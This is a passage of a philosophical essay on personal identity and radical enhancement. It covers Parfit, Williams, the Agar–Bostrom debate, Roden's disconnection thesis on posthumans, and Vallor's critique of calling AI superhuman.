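Someone who adds devices to her brain might survive every addition and yet, centuries later, have almost none of the memories, tastes and aims she began with. It would be doubtful whether the technology had enhanced her, even if she had never died. An enhancement has to benefit someone, so enough of the original person must remain to receive the benefit.

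### Fading links in an unbroken chain

Derek Parfit's distinction between psychological connectedness and continuity helps describe how much of a self remains. He called connectedness strong if a person has, from one day to the next, at least half as many direct links, such as memories and intentions, as nearly every actual person has.

Continuity consists of overlapping chains of strong connectedness. A woman of eighty may remember nothing about being six, but she remembers being forty, at forty she remembered being fifteen, and at fifteen she remembered being six. She is therefore continuous with the child she was, although few direct links join them.

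Suppose that each year a person loses 2 per cent of her remaining psychological links to her original self. About 36 per cent are left after 50 years (0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36) and about two in a billion after 1,000. But each year's mind shares nearly everything with the next year's, so psychological continuity is never broken. These figures are illustrative, since nobody knows how to count psychological links, and real ones do not fade at a steady rate.

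Growth can make the original person an equally small part of the whole even if she loses nothing. The last column of the table assumes that she keeps every link while her mind grows by 2 per cent a year.

| Years | Original links left after losing 2 per cent a year | Original links as a share of a mind that loses none and grows 2 per cent a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 98% |
| 50 | 36% | 37% |
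| 200 | 1.8% | 1.9% |
| 1,000 | 1.7 in a billion | 2.5 in a billion |

After 1,000 years of loss, she would need to have started with about 600 million links to expect even one to remain. With growth, she still has every link after the same 1,000 years, but in a mind 400 million times as large. The links preserve her in a useful sense only if they still affect what that mind thinks and does. They could survive without any influence, like a diary in an attic that the family never reads.

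Parfit thought connectedness mattered more than continuity. Most people would mind a great deal if they lost all their present memories and aims, even if they lost them gradually and gained others. If only continuity mattered, they should not mind. On Parfit's view, someone offered a thousand years of life has good reason to care about the first century but much less to care about the last.

### Boredom or loss of self

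The philosopher Bernard Williams argued in *The Makropulos Case* (1973) that an endless life could not give people what they want from it. The title comes from a play by Karel Čapek in which an elixir has kept Elina Makropulos at the age of 42 for three hundred years. She has become cold and indifferent and refuses another dose.

Williams did not think Elina Makropulos was bored with her long life only because of her temperament. If a person's character stays fixed, only a limited range of things can matter to them, and in an endless life all of them will eventually happen. If their character keeps changing, they may never be bored, but what satisfies the later person may have nothing to do with the earlier one's reasons for living on. Williams therefore set two conditions for an endless life worth wanting. The person who lives it must be me, and the life must be suitably related to the aims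 I have now.

Critics have mostly attacked the claim about boredom. In *Destiny and Desire*, Blackford (2021) reports Martha Nussbaum's suspicion that the claim reflects Williams's own temperament, and Richard Momeyer's reply that the world is too varied to exhaust and that desires such as those for food and sex renew themselves. Momeyer's reply is convincing for a life of several centuries but less so for an endless one, because Williams was looking for desires that give someone a reason to stay alive. The desire for dinner rarely does this, since people want dinner because they already expect to be alive this evening.

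Williams's second condition can also seem too strict. A person might care about the next fifty years, and the person she has become by then might care about the fifty after that. The person at each stage would have good reasons to continue, although the first would have no particular interest in the twentieth. Such a life could be worthwhile throughout, but it would not fulfil one person's wish to live forever, because nobody in the series would have aims that reached that far.

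Vinge's worry about very long lives has the same structure as Williams's. He thought a mind that stopped growing would end up repeating itself, while one that kept growing would have no fellow-feeling for its original self. Unlike Williams, who considers what the earlier person wants from the later life, Vinge considers how the later mind regards the earlier one.

A young woman who longs to understand mathematics might be delighted to learn that in 500 years she will be a great mathematician who rarely thinks about her youth. That future meets Williams's condition, because it fulfils an aim she has now, but it would still trouble Vinge. Williams's condition is the better test of an enhancement, since the earlier person is the one who must decide whether to accept it.

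### What human values are worth to a posthuman

The philosopher Nicholas Agar argues that radical enhancement would usually fail such a test. *Thoughts about our species' future* (2010), a summary of his book *Humanity's End*, defines radical enhancement as raising human abilities to levels that "greatly exceed what is currently possible for human beings". Agar accepts moderate enhancement, which would keep people close to the level of Einstein or a champion sprinter.

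In *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, Bostrom (2008) argues the opposite, that becoming posthuman could be good for most people. The essay predates both of Agar's books on the subject but addresses most of the same arguments.

Agar's main argument in *Humanity's End* rests on what he calls species-relativism, the view that members of one species may properly value experiences that have no value for members of another. Agar (2014), *Letter from Agar to Danaher on latest IEET articles*, gives the examples of love for a spouse and a lifelong passion for Jane Austen's novels. People care about Austen because of what she tells them about human beings. He writes that there is "nothing objectively inferior about being posthuman", or about being a chimpanzee, but his own values make it a mistake for him to become one.

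Bostrom replies that greater powers need not spoil simpler pleasures, since someone who has learned to enjoy Schoenberg may still delight in folk songs. He adds that some reasons to act apply only while a person has a certain nature. Someone who needs sleep has a reason to go to bed, but needing sleep is no reason to refuse a change that would remove the need.

This works for sleep but not for love. A man who loves his wife does not usually think it would be just as good to stop loving her and no longer need her. Bostrom partly concedes this. He imagines a Mr Bloggs who is deeply committed to his wife, and one of her strongest wishes is that he not become posthuman. Bostrom accepts that the change might then be bad for Mr Bloggs, but he thinks most people's commitments would survive enhancement and that greater abilities would help them complete their projects.

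Bronstein (2010), in *Book review*, sides with Agar, pointing out that few humans enjoy picking lice out of one another's hair, as chimpanzees do. This comparison is weaker evidence about people who become posthuman than about beings born posthuman. No human used to be a chimpanzee, but a person who became posthuman would begin with human attachments and could try to keep them.

Blackford raises a different objection, that human values may include a dislike of human limits. Someone who has always resented forgetting things and growing old would be acting on her own values if she accepted enhancement. Agar's argument therefore works better as advice to people who mainly value what enhancement threatens than as a rule for all humans.

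### Memories that no longer matter

In *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014), Agar turns from values to memory. As the philosopher John Danaher summarises the argument for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, remembering is partly reconstruction. The brain stores an outline of an event and fills it in with the person's present knowledge and interests. Ronald Reagan, who had Alzheimer's disease, reportedly forgot that he had been president. Agar suggests that the outlines of his memories of the presidency may have survived while the disease destroyed the background knowledge needed to fill them in.

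An enhanced person could look up any event in her past, but might not find it worth remembering. Agar gives the example of Anaplian, a character in Iain M. Banks's novel *Matter* who comes from a world with sixteenth-century technology. After her enhancements she can sense radio waves and switch off pain, and she cares less and less about who she used to be.

Bostrom had answered an earlier version of this worry from the philosopher Walter Glannon, who argued that a life of more than 200 years was undesirable because memories and intentions could not keep someone the same person for so long. Bostrom replied that some projects could take centuries and that old people often remember early adulthood well. Enhancement could also improve memory, and the review of *Truly Human Enhancement* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews makes this point against Agar.

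These replies deal with forgetting but not with indifference, since a perfect memory would not help an enhanced person who had no interest in her past. But people also value memories for reasons other than the difficulty of what they did. Many adults treasure the memory of learning to ride a bicycle because of who taught them, even though riding one is now easy. An enhanced person might similarly value her human years as the start of her life.

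Psychological research gives Agar and Glannon some support. *Enhancement and Identity* cites research finding that people's autobiographical memories contribute both to their picture of who they are and to their sense of having remained the same person. This is evidence about when people feel continuous with their past, but it cannot show whether they actually are.

Bostrom lists conditions under which the case that a person keeps her identity through a change is strongest. The change adds abilities while leaving her able to use her old ones, and it happens gradually and by her free choice. She keeps her memories and many of her desires and relationships, and the change fits the story of her life.

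Meeting these conditions would keep connectedness high but limit how radical the enhancement could be. A friend's one-second pause would feel like more than eleven days to a mind running a million times faster than a human one. Such a mind would find it hard to keep up an old friendship without slowing down.

### The burden of proof

Agar says that radical enhancement might destroy a person's identity, and that its advocates have to show that it would not. *The Species-Relativist Argument* (2011), a post on Danaher's blog Philosophical Disquisitions, points out that such a precautionary rule is incomplete until it specifies how bad the feared outcome must be, how good the evidence for it must be, and what people should do about it.

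The rule also has to account for the fact that people who refuse enhancement will age and die, which ends connectedness altogether. When Danaher raised this objection, Agar replied that it can be reasonable to jump from a runaway car heading for a cliff, even though the jump may kill you. He would still rather survive with moderate enhancements, and he says his argument gives no grounds for rejecting radical life extension. That is a large concession, because a person can change a great deal in a thousand years without becoming more intelligent.

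### Growing up a second time

Bostrom's best argument compares becoming posthuman with growing up. An adult has far greater mental powers than an infant and remembers nothing of infancy. If the infant and the adult still count as the same person, then so should a human and the posthuman they become, provided the change is no more profound. If growing up does break identity, then such a break can be harmless, because nobody thinks it is bad for a child to grow up.

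The comparison with growing up refutes the idea that losing most of one's psychological links is always a misfortune. But it covers only changes "no more profound" than that, and a Singularity might bring much larger ones. A newborn's brain roughly quadruples in weight by adulthood, while an implant that doubled in capacity every year would quadruple in two years and keep growing.

Agar also doubts that a good first transition makes a second one good. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Radical Enhancement and Perpetual Childhood* (2014) quotes his definition of adulthood as the stage when a being can make "final and decisive plans" about its life. Parents rightly stop an eight-year-old from marrying or joining the army, because the adult she becomes will be a better judge. Someone who expects radical enhancement puts herself in the child's position. Her plans become provisional, and she has no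 posthuman parents to tell her which of them her later self will value.

Danaher objects that this definition nearly settles the question in advance, and he doubts that one stage of a life has authority over another. Agar answers that the authority comes from the ability to reason well about one's life. This would seem to give an enhanced person who reasoned better more authority than an ordinary adult, and Agar accepts that for people who expect to be enhanced. He says those who don't can ignore the verdict of a posthuman they will never become, just as a child could escape the authority of her adult self if she could decide not to grow up, though he adds that most children do want to grow up.

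Agar fears that enhancement could become a perpetual childhood, in which a person at each stage is waiting for a more mature one. The word "childhood" is too strong, since a woman of thirty can make binding decisions while expecting to be wiser at sixty. But rapid growth could weaken her reasons to begin anything. Suppose her working speed doubles every year, and she has a task that would take ten years at her present speed. If she starts now, she will finish in about three years. Waiting two years before starting would delay the finish by less than six months, so she would have little reason to struggle with the task today.

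Children also know more about what they are choosing than people considering radical enhancement do. Children can watch adults and ask them questions, but nobody has yet undergone radical enhancement. Blackford compares enhancement to an open-ended adventure rather than to training as a doctor, and recommends taking small steps. Danaher replies that the first volunteers could guide those who followed.

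Reports from radically enhanced people would help, but their approval would be weak evidence if their values had changed. Agar uses the film *Invasion of the Body Snatchers* (1956), in which people taken over by aliens keep all their memories but lose the capacity for love and ambition. These people find life much better and urge everyone else to join them. Growing up passes a stricter test, because children usually want it beforehand and adults are usually glad of it afterwards. A radical enhancement that people wanted both before and after it would have a good claim to be their own.

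### Shared memories

When a self grows, there is still only one person at any time to answer for its past. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit used imaginary cases to explore the further questions that arise when minds share their contents. In one case, surgeons copy some of Paul's memories into Jane's brain. She then seems to remember being in Venice and seeing a white church across the water against a dark cloud, although she has never been there.

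Suppose Paul had stolen a painting on that trip and Jane received the memory of that too. She would remember the theft as if she had committed it and might feel terrible, but she would not be guilty. Paul would still be guilty even if surgeons erased his memory of it. Responsibility depends on who made the decision and carried it out, so people who share memories can still be responsible for their own acts. But they would need records to tell whether they had actually done what they felt guilty about.

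Promises of secrecy would be harder to keep if people could share memories directly or merge. A doctor who gave a friend access to her memory would also reveal her patients' secrets. If the two then merged, the resulting person might inherit both the doctor's promise to stay silent and the friend's promise to tell a newspaper everything she knew.

Parfit also considered how merging would change a person's character. If someone who hates red hair and always votes Labour merges with someone who loves red hair and always votes Conservative, the result is a floating voter with no opinion about red hair. Two people with compatible tastes would lose less, since the merged person could keep both sets.

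Repeated mergers dilute a person much faster than growth does. Suppose someone merges with a new partner every year, and each side contributes half of the result. Her original self makes up about a thousandth of the whole after ten mergers, and less than two billionths after twenty-nine. Growth of 2 per cent a year would take more than a thousand years to dilute her that much.

In *A World of Views*, Veitas and Weinbaum (2014) imagine people, machines and organisations exchanging parts of their worldviews while remaining distinct. Each worldview would consist of modules of beliefs, values and strategies that its holder could add, drop or replace. This would protect boundaries better than merging. But people judge a new value by the values they already have, so someone who replaced enough modules would eventually choose by standards she had once rejected.

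### One life in several copies

Suppose Ruth borrows £10,000 and then has herself copied, so that five people remember taking out the loan. The lender should get £10,000 back, not £50,000, and the simplest rule would make all five jointly responsible for the debt, like partners in a firm. A promise to live with her husband is harder to share, because all five remember making it but he agreed to live with one person.

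Punishment is harder still. If Ruth had committed a robbery before the copying, imprisoning all five for ten years each would impose fifty years for one crime. Imprisoning only one would leave free four people who remember planning the robbery and have the same character. Crimes after the copying are easier to judge, because only the copy who commits a crime is guilty, unless the crime carries out a plan that all five inherited.

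Copying also upsets ordinary self-interest. Ruth might reasonably work through a miserable year to enjoy the next one, because she experiences both the misery and the reward. If she has one copy do the miserable work while four go on holiday, none of them experiences both. The worker remembers agreeing to the plan and is nearly identical to the others on the first morning, but her year is still miserable, and she can fairly complain that the others are enjoying the benefits.

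If the five merged again at the end, one person would remember both the work and the holidays, which would be closer to an ordinary life in which effort earns a reward. The worker would also have less reason to resist the end of her separate existence, because merging would preserve a year of experience that no one else had, while deletion would destroy it. She might still resist if she had come to value things the others did not.

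### Thinking of oneself as a process

Alexander Chislenko, a contributor to Hanson's 1998 symposium, thought that fear of such changes came from an outdated idea of identity. He observed that changing something beyond recognition, even for the better, looks much like destroying it, and he called this "death forward". He regarded the problem as subjective, so he proposed a subjective solution, which was to give up the idea of a static identity and "think of yourself as a process".

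The view that a self is a process has much in its favour. Living people are always changing, and a process can continue through change, as a conversation does when its subject changes. Someone who thought of herself this way would not need to find a part of her mind that must never change.

But a process can continue after everything valuable in it has gone. A fire that spreads from a fireplace to the forest is one continuous process, even if it burns down the house. Agar uses dementia, which is also gradual, to show that people can have good reason to resist a change however slowly it comes. The person who loses 2 per cent of her links each year remains a single process for a thousand years, but Chislenko's advice gives her no way to tell whether she should welcome this.

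A defender of a process view could answer the objection by adding that each stage must guide the next according to its own aims. That would exclude dementia, which nobody guides, but not a long series of changes in which each stage approved of the next even though the first would have been horrified by the last.

### A group mind with individual members

The novelist David Brin, another contributor to the symposium, wanted selves to stay separate. He disliked the idea, which he associated with the theologian Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, that everyone will combine into one godlike being. He especially disliked the version in which that being absorbs all individuals and then thinks only one thought at a time. His novel *Earth* describes an alternative in which people remain individuals while contributing to a new layer of planetary consciousness. He thought this would let people have both individuality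 and a shared mind.

The layered mind would avoid the problems of merging, at least at first. Each member would keep her own memories, remain bound by her own promises and still be responsible for what she did. The new layer could be responsible for its own decisions, as a company is for its contracts.

Brin's arrangement leaves open which layer would be in charge. Neurons remain separate cells while contributing to a human mind, but a person makes decisions without considering them and may knowingly kill some by drinking. A planetary mind that could shape its members' thoughts might make them serve purposes they had not chosen, even if they remained distinct. Without that power it would be safer, but it might be little more than a well-informed public.

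Members of a larger mind could protect themselves by keeping the right to leave and enough memory and ability of their own to live outside it. That protection would weaken with time. Someone who had relied on the larger mind for a century to remember and reason for her might still be free to leave, but she would lose most of what she had become.

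## Posthumans as a break in descent from humanity

Someone who could no longer live outside a larger mind would be an extreme case of the dependence everyone already has. People depend on farms, languages and power grids, which in turn depend on people. In *The Disconnection Thesis* (2012), the philosopher David Roden bases a version of the discontinuity reading on this mutual dependence. In his view, posthumans would be descendants of the human world that no longer belonged to it. Such a break could happen even if people fully understood posthumans and nobody lost their self.

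Most writers define posthumans by their abilities. Bostrom calls a being posthuman if at least one of its central capacities, such as cognition, greatly exceeds what any human can now reach without new technology. Roden avoids this approach because our descendants might lose some abilities while gaining others. He imagines people who come to share a rich, wordless form of thought and eventually no longer need language or hold beliefs that a sentence could express. There may be no common scale for judging whether this is an improvement or a decline. Roden claims only that human descendants "could cease to be human by virtue of a history of technical alteration".

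### The wide human

Roden distinguishes the biological species, which he calls narrow humanity, from the "Wide Human", a planet-wide network of people, languages, institutions, tools and domestic animals. Anything that depends on the network to keep functioning and also contributes to it in some way belongs to it, including toothbrushes and pet pigs.

People and technology depend on each other. A financial market would stop without people to run it, and a person can multiply 4,738 by 296 only because she has learned numerals and a method that others invented. Technology has also changed human bodies, since dairy farming favoured genes that let adults digest milk. Roden sees this long interdependence as part of how people became human, while some writers conclude from it that people are already posthuman.

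Anything that the network produces by a technical process is what Roden calls a wide descendant, and so is anything that a wide descendant produces in this way. A robot that people build is therefore a wide descendant, and so is a second robot that the first one designs. Uploads and genetically altered children also qualify. According to the disconnection thesis, a wide descendant is posthuman if and only if it meets one of two conditions:

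1. It has ceased to belong to the Wide Human as a result of technical alteration.
2. It is a wide descendant of such a being.

The second condition covers robots built on a distant asteroid by other robots that had already left the network. The new robots could not cease to belong to the network because they were never in it. Taken literally, the condition would also cover their descendants, even if those descendants came back and grew dependent on human society. Roden's later wording in *Disconnection at the Limit* (2018) avoids this by requiring that a posthuman now acts outside the network.

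### What it takes to leave

A being leaves the network by going "feral", which means becoming able to function and replicate without it. Roden observed that the AI systems of his day could not do this because people had to build, maintain and power them. Today's systems still run in data centres that people supply and repair.

In his book *Posthuman Life* (2014), Roden added that only agents can disconnect. Otherwise, a discarded phone would count as posthuman. His standard for agency is low. An agent must maintain itself and have some "functional autonomy", the ability to exploit its surroundings to survive, but it need not speak or give reasons for what it does.

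Suppose a surgeon has implants that give her a thousand times the memory of anyone else and let her follow a hundred operations at once. Her colleagues can rarely make sense of her decisions. But her implants need electricity and spare parts, her hospital pays her, and her patients rely on her. She is posthuman by Bostrom's definition but not by Roden's, because she still depends on the human network and contributes to it.

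Suppose a mining company builds robots about as clever as beetles to collect scrap metal. Its engineers alter them so that they can run on sunlight, repair themselves and build copies of themselves from ore. The company goes bankrupt, and the robots keep multiplying in the desert with no one to direct or supply them. They are posthuman by Roden's definition, although any competent engineer could explain everything they do.

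| Case | Is it an agent? | Can it function and replicate outside the network? | Did technical alteration make it independent? | Is it posthuman? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia, the enhanced surgeon | Yes | No | No | No |
| The mining robots | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A discarded phone | No | No | No | No |
| Farm goats that escape to an empty island | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Roden thinks beings with less than human abilities are unlikely to disconnect, but he does not rule it out. He usually has more powerful agents in mind, though power is not part of either of his two conditions.

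These cases show that Roden's break differs from a break in understanding or selfhood. Unenhanced people might be unable to understand Nadia, and she might not be the person she was before her implants. The robots raise neither problem. Anyone who fears a break in understanding or selfhood therefore has more reason to worry about Nadia than about the robots.

Rick Searle raises a related objection in *The King of Weird Futures* (2015), a review of Roden's book on the blog Utopia or Dystopia. Animals isolated on an island can quickly come to differ from their relatives elsewhere, but technology now develops rapidly all over the world, and the human network has far more resources than anything that leaves it. Searle therefore expects the most radical changes to come from inside the network. Roden replied below the review that he had "some sympathy" with the criticism and called the point "extremely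 well made". The objection is a good reason not to treat disconnection as the main source of strange futures, though it doesn't refute Roden's definition, which leaves open what posthumans would be like.

### Membership without a human essence

An essential property is one that every member of a kind must have. If rationality were essential to being human, any descendant who lost it would no longer be human, and people could judge the change by asking how much rationality is worth. Roden compares this method to negative theology, which describes God only by saying what God is not. Although convenient, the method requires a human essence, and Roden argues that the best scientific explanations of how species and societies arose do not involve essences.

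Roden takes his alternative from biology. Ernst Mayr defined a species as a population whose members can breed with one another but not with outsiders. Some philosophers infer that a species is itself an individual, with parts and a history, and that an animal is part of it as a branch is part of a tree. Roden thinks of the Wide Human in the same way. A cutting from a rose bush is no longer part of the bush, even though it is the same sort of plant. Similarly, a posthuman could leave the Wide Human and at first still closely resemble it.

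Agar had proposed using Mayr's test directly, defining posthumans as people whose enhancements prevent them from breeding with everyone else. Roden objects that reproductive barriers matter less once technicians can move genes between species, and that the test cannot apply to machines. Kasper Raus, who reviewed Roden's *Posthuman Life* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, was convinced by its argument that posthumans could exist even if there is no human essence.

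However, the network raises a similar question if machines gradually take over every job in it, until no people are left but the cities and markets still run. No machine has left the network, so none is posthuman on Roden's definition. He could answer that a network without people would no longer be the Wide Human. But then containing people would be essential to the network, and he would have moved the essence from the person to the system. In 2018 Roden worried that the Wide Human might be "just another reification of 'us'", an abstraction he was treating as real.

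### Why posthumans must come first

Roden argues that nobody can know what posthumans would be like until some exist. Disconnection could result from technologies that have little in common, and only a working prototype can prove for sure that a technology is feasible. He also thinks disconnection would probably be "diachronically emergent", meaning that no one could infer the outcome from the starting conditions without letting the process run.

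A rule of arithmetic illustrates this. The rule halves a number if it is even, and triples it and adds one if it is odd. Applied repeatedly, it takes 26 to 1 in ten steps, but 27 needs 111 steps and climbs to 9,232 along the way. Nothing obvious about 27 suggests this, and the simplest way to find out is to apply the rule.

In *Speculative Posthumanism and The Disconnection Thesis*, Roden (2011) argued that a computer powerful enough to simulate a disconnection in advance might itself be able to set off a singularity. He also gives the historical example of George Boole and Gottlob Frege, whose nineteenth-century work on formal languages later shaped computer programming. Forecasters of the time could not have foreseen the industrial consequences.

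This is a good argument against detailed forecasts, but Roden's further conclusion that the morally important features of a disconnection would be unpredictable is too strong. People can sometimes predict an outcome without knowing the steps, as when a weak chess player expects Kasparov to win. Under Roden's own definition, an agent maintains itself, so it has to get energy and materials from somewhere. We can therefore predict, before anyone builds a posthuman, that it may compete with people for them.

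### Judging what does not yet exist

If present technology could lead to posthumans, people seem to have a duty to consider whether that would be good or bad, which Roden calls "accounting" for posthumans. But they may be unable to do this, and it would be irresponsible to consider only what technology will do to humans and modestly enhanced humans, "discounting" the possibility of posthumans. Roden calls this the posthuman impasse.

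Part of the difficulty is that a posthuman might lack a sense of self. Liberal ethics puts great weight on a person's ability to form and pursue her own idea of a good life. Roden borrows the philosopher Thomas Metzinger's idea of a swarm intelligence, made up of many mobile units, whose experience might be radically impersonal. If it had no sense of being someone whose life could go well or badly, it would be hard to say what respecting its autonomy would mean.

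Roden's solution is that people cannot judge posthumans in advance but could do so once posthumans exist. Since people have an interest in judging them, they also have an interest in making that possible, by making posthumans or becoming posthuman. In 2011 Roden preferred becoming posthuman to watching others do it, because those who took part might be able to shape the result.

An interest in finding something out can be outweighed. Someone with an unidentified mushroom has an interest in knowing whether it is poisonous and could find out by eating it, but that interest is a poor reason to eat it. Roden considers an objection of this kind based on the precautionary principle, which puts the burden of proof on those who want to do something that might cause great harm.

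Roden answers that the strictest version of the precautionary principle is self-defeating, because a ban on every technology with uncertain long-term effects would rule out almost any decision about technology, including a decision to give one up. A more reasonable version requires some evidence of danger before anyone restricts an activity. But if disconnections are unpredictable, that evidence will not exist until a technology is nearly ready to produce one. Roden concludes that trying to create posthumans is compatible with reasonable caution.

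This conclusion goes further than his argument. If the evidence appears just before a disconnection, one could argue for developing technology up to that point and then stopping. The mining company could test its self-copying robots in a sealed hall before releasing any into the desert. The argument would support going further only if people had no other way to learn what mattered, and then they might learn of a disaster too late to prevent it.

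Another problem with becoming posthuman in order to judge posthuman life is that the judge's standards might change too. Agar illustrated this with body snatchers whose victims approve of their new lives. Roden came close to conceding the point in 2018, when he wrote that people cannot deliberate about becoming posthuman without pre-empting their own deliberation. The change would alter both the person deciding and the standards they used.

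### Whether anyone could interpret them

The American philosopher Donald Davidson gave reasons to doubt that any thinking being could be wholly alien. He asked how someone could understand an unknown language without a dictionary. She might notice that a speaker utters a certain sentence whenever it starts to rain. To conclude that the sentence means "it is raining", she has to assume that the speaker has noticed the rain too. Davidson called this process radical interpretation. It relies on what he called the principle of charity, the assumption that speakers are mostly right and reasonable. If no interpreter could make sense of a creature in this way, he saw no grounds for saying that it had thoughts.

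Roden, in *On Reason and Spectral Machines*, sets out Davidson's further argument that to believe something is to hold it true, which requires understanding that one could be mistaken. That requires the ability to see that others may have true or false beliefs about the same thing, which requires a shared language. People say that a dog knows its master is home. If the master is also president of the bank, does the dog know that the president of the bank is home? Davidson thought we have no real idea how to settle such questions about creatures without speech. If he is right, any posthumans with beliefs would use language, and we should in principle be able to interpret them.

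Roden replies that this doesn't mean humans could interpret posthumans. Perhaps only other posthumans could, just as a coded letter is readable in principle but only by someone with the key. We therefore learn little about posthumans from Davidson's conclusion unless he also says who the interpreter is and what that interpreter can do.

In *Reduction, Elimination and Radical Uninterpretability*, Roden also tries to turn Davidson's own theory against him. He imagines a "hyperplastic" agent, which can make changes as fine as it likes to any part of itself without losing this ability. If it dislikes a memory associated with the taste of milk, it can find the connections responsible and alter them. The argument has four steps:

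1. Davidson held that every mental event is a physical event, but that no strict laws connect physical descriptions with descriptions of beliefs and desires.
2. A hyperplastic agent that changed its physical structure could therefore not reliably infer what it would believe or want afterwards.
3. People get by with rough rules, such as expecting to keep a belief until they find evidence against it. These rules depend on a fairly stable brain, and the agent could rewrite its own at any time.
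4. Talk of beliefs and desires would therefore be useless to the agent for predicting itself or others like it, and equally useless to a human interpreter.

The weak point is the third step, because an agent that can change everything about itself won't necessarily do so. An agent with long-term plans would have a strong reason to keep some of its structure stable, since otherwise it might lose interest in finishing them. The old rules would still work for the stable part, and people could start interpreting the agent from there. Roden accepts that full hyperplasticity is an ideal limit that may be impossible, and says he introduces it as a warning against assuming that all agents resemble us. The warning succeeds, but it doesn't show that uninterpretable agents are likely.

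Roden also doesn't think that human minds have fixed limits of the kind McGinn called cognitive closure. People already think with the help of notation and machines, and the technology that created posthumans might also create beings who could think in both human and posthuman ways and act as go-betweens. But he allows that posthuman thought might be incomprehensible to anyone who had not undergone a similar change. Whether unenhanced people faced such a break in understanding would depend on how the disconnection happened.

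### Partial independence and practical guidance

Independence comes in degrees. Suppose the mining robots make 95 per cent of their own parts but steal the rest from a warehouse. Roden accepts such cases, comparing disconnection to the formation of a species, which can be slow and incomplete. He also suggests that some wordless thinkers might keep some of the ability to talk with humans.

A concept with blurred edges can still be useful, as "species" is, but Roden's definition also combines two relations that can occur separately. To belong to the Wide Human, a thing must both depend on the network and contribute to it. The thieving robots can't replicate without the warehouse but contribute nothing, so strictly speaking they do not belong. A self-sufficient machine that sold metal to people every day would not belong either, because it would not depend on the network. Calling both of these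 "disconnected" hides the difference that would matter most to their neighbours, which is that the robots steal and the machine trades.

In 2018 Roden went further and said his thesis has no criteria for determining when a disconnection occurs. This makes the thesis hard to use in law or policy, because a regulator told to prevent disconnections, or to permit only good ones, would not know what to look for. Searle complains that the book offers little guidance on dangers that could destroy both humans and posthumans, and he fears that posthumans will come from wherever there is the most money, such as military or corporate competition.

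Roden's defence is that he describes what could exist without recommending it. This defence is incomplete, because he also says that people have an interest in making posthumans. It is therefore fair to ask which ones and under what safeguards. Raus adds that an agent is not necessarily a moral agent, since moral agency may also require moral emotions and motives. The mining robots would meet Roden's standard of agency without having any idea that they could wrong someone.

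### Continuity through a gradual process

Veitas and Weinbaum start from a view much like Roden's but hope to preserve continuity. They describe society as a network of people, machines and organisations, and think its future depends more on how these agents interact than on what each is like. They speak of an "intelligence expansion" rather than the intelligence explosion Good expected. This expansion may be fast or slow, and it began with the first toolmakers some 2.5 million years ago.

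A feedback loop drives the process. Better models of the world let people change their surroundings more effectively, and people then need better models to deal with the changed surroundings. Farming, for example, made food more reliable, but it led to settlements that needed storage, waste disposal and rules for trading with strangers. Solving those problems produced more knowledge, which allowed larger settlements. Veitas and Weinbaum think the world is now changing faster than people can model it, which makes society fragile. They propose replacing fixed hierarchies such as nation states with temporary coalitions, organised like open-source software projects, in which very different kinds of agent could cooperate.

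They also say that someone a thousand times more intelligent than the brightest human could "hardly, if at all, be recognized as human". They could answer this worry with Roden's thesis, under which such a person would still belong to the Wide Human if she kept her place in the network.

But a gradual process does not guarantee that she would keep it. Roden allows that a disconnection could take many lifetimes, with each generation needing the network slightly less than the one before. Veitas and Weinbaum expect future abundance to free agents from competing for resources, and in their account cooperation is optional. That abundance could also free agents from needing one another, a need that does much to hold the Wide Human together. If some chose to live entirely apart, a peaceful and gradual transition could still end in the break Roden describes.

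## Objections to assumptions behind both readings

Roden defined a break without ranking anyone's abilities, but most writers on the Singularity rank them. Although Kurzweil and Vinge disagree about how human the future will be, both treat intelligence as a quantity that people have and technology can increase. Critics from several traditions reject this assumption or others that the two readings share. If they are right, some of the dispute between enhancement and discontinuity rests on a poor description of what people are now.

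### Intelligence as a quantity

*The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think* (2024), by the philosopher Shannon Vallor, recounts an exchange with Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of machine learning, at a conference in 2023. Vallor began to ask him how a system without self-reflection, empathy or moral intelligence could become superhuman just by solving problems faster. Before she could finish, Bengio asked, "You don't think that your brain is a machine?" He then asked why a silicon machine could not perform the same computations.

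Vallor doubts that brains are computers but accepts that they might be. Her complaint is that Bengio had answered a different question. Even if the brain computes, it does not follow that a human life consists of completing tasks. Her argument has three steps:

1. To be superhuman is to have human powers to a greater degree, or to have them together with others.
2. AI systems cannot feel pain, joy or love, and have no sense of their place in the world.
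3. So anyone who calls these systems superhuman has left those powers out of their idea of a human being.

Vallor defends the first step by pointing to how people use the word "superhuman". Nobody calls a cheetah superhuman, although it outruns everyone. Superman counts as superhuman because he loves, grieves and doubts as people do, only more intensely, and not just because he can fly, which a rocket can also do. Bengio, by contrast, applies the word to any AI that "outperforms humans on a vast array of tasks". Vallor observes that by that kind of standard, superhumans arrived during the Second World War with Colossus, the British code-breaking computer, which beat people at one task.

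The second step, that machines cannot feel, is harder to establish because one would have to know which features of the brain feeling depends on. Vallor told Nautilus that a brain and a machine-learning model are "only superficially analogous" in structure and function. That is a reason to doubt that machines can feel, but it does not show that they cannot, since birds and aeroplanes both fly despite their different structures.

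The objection barely weakens the idea of a break in understanding. Good defined his machine by its intellectual abilities alone, and a machine that feels nothing could still drive change or reach conclusions that nobody can follow. If Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, for example, the proof could be too hard for people to follow even if Claude felt nothing.

The enhancement reading is more vulnerable because it depends on "more intelligent" meaning something close to "better off" or "more fully human". Suppose an ordinary person scores 10 each for calculation, moral judgement and play, while a machine scores 1,000, 5 and 0. If intelligence is the average score, the machine has 335 and the person has 10. If it is the lowest score, the machine has 0 and the person still has 10. Nothing about the two minds determines which rule to use. Hanson doubted that one scale could rank goldfish, people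 and greater minds, and a similar doubt applies to the abilities of a single person.

Bengio's question contains the best reply to Vallor. If the brain is a machine, then some machine can have moral judgement and a capacity for play, and a later one might surpass people in both. A mind that surpassed people in everything would rank above them under either rule. Vallor gives no reason to think such a mind is impossible, but machines' success at tasks is not evidence that one will exist.

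Vallor also fears that this way of talking changes how people see themselves. When she says in public that ChatGPT only generates expected patterns of language, someone is likely to answer seriously, "But so are we." A person who believed this might welcome an implant that tripled her output at work but left her bored by her children. She would consider it an enhancement because she had already stopped seeing that kind of boredom as a loss.

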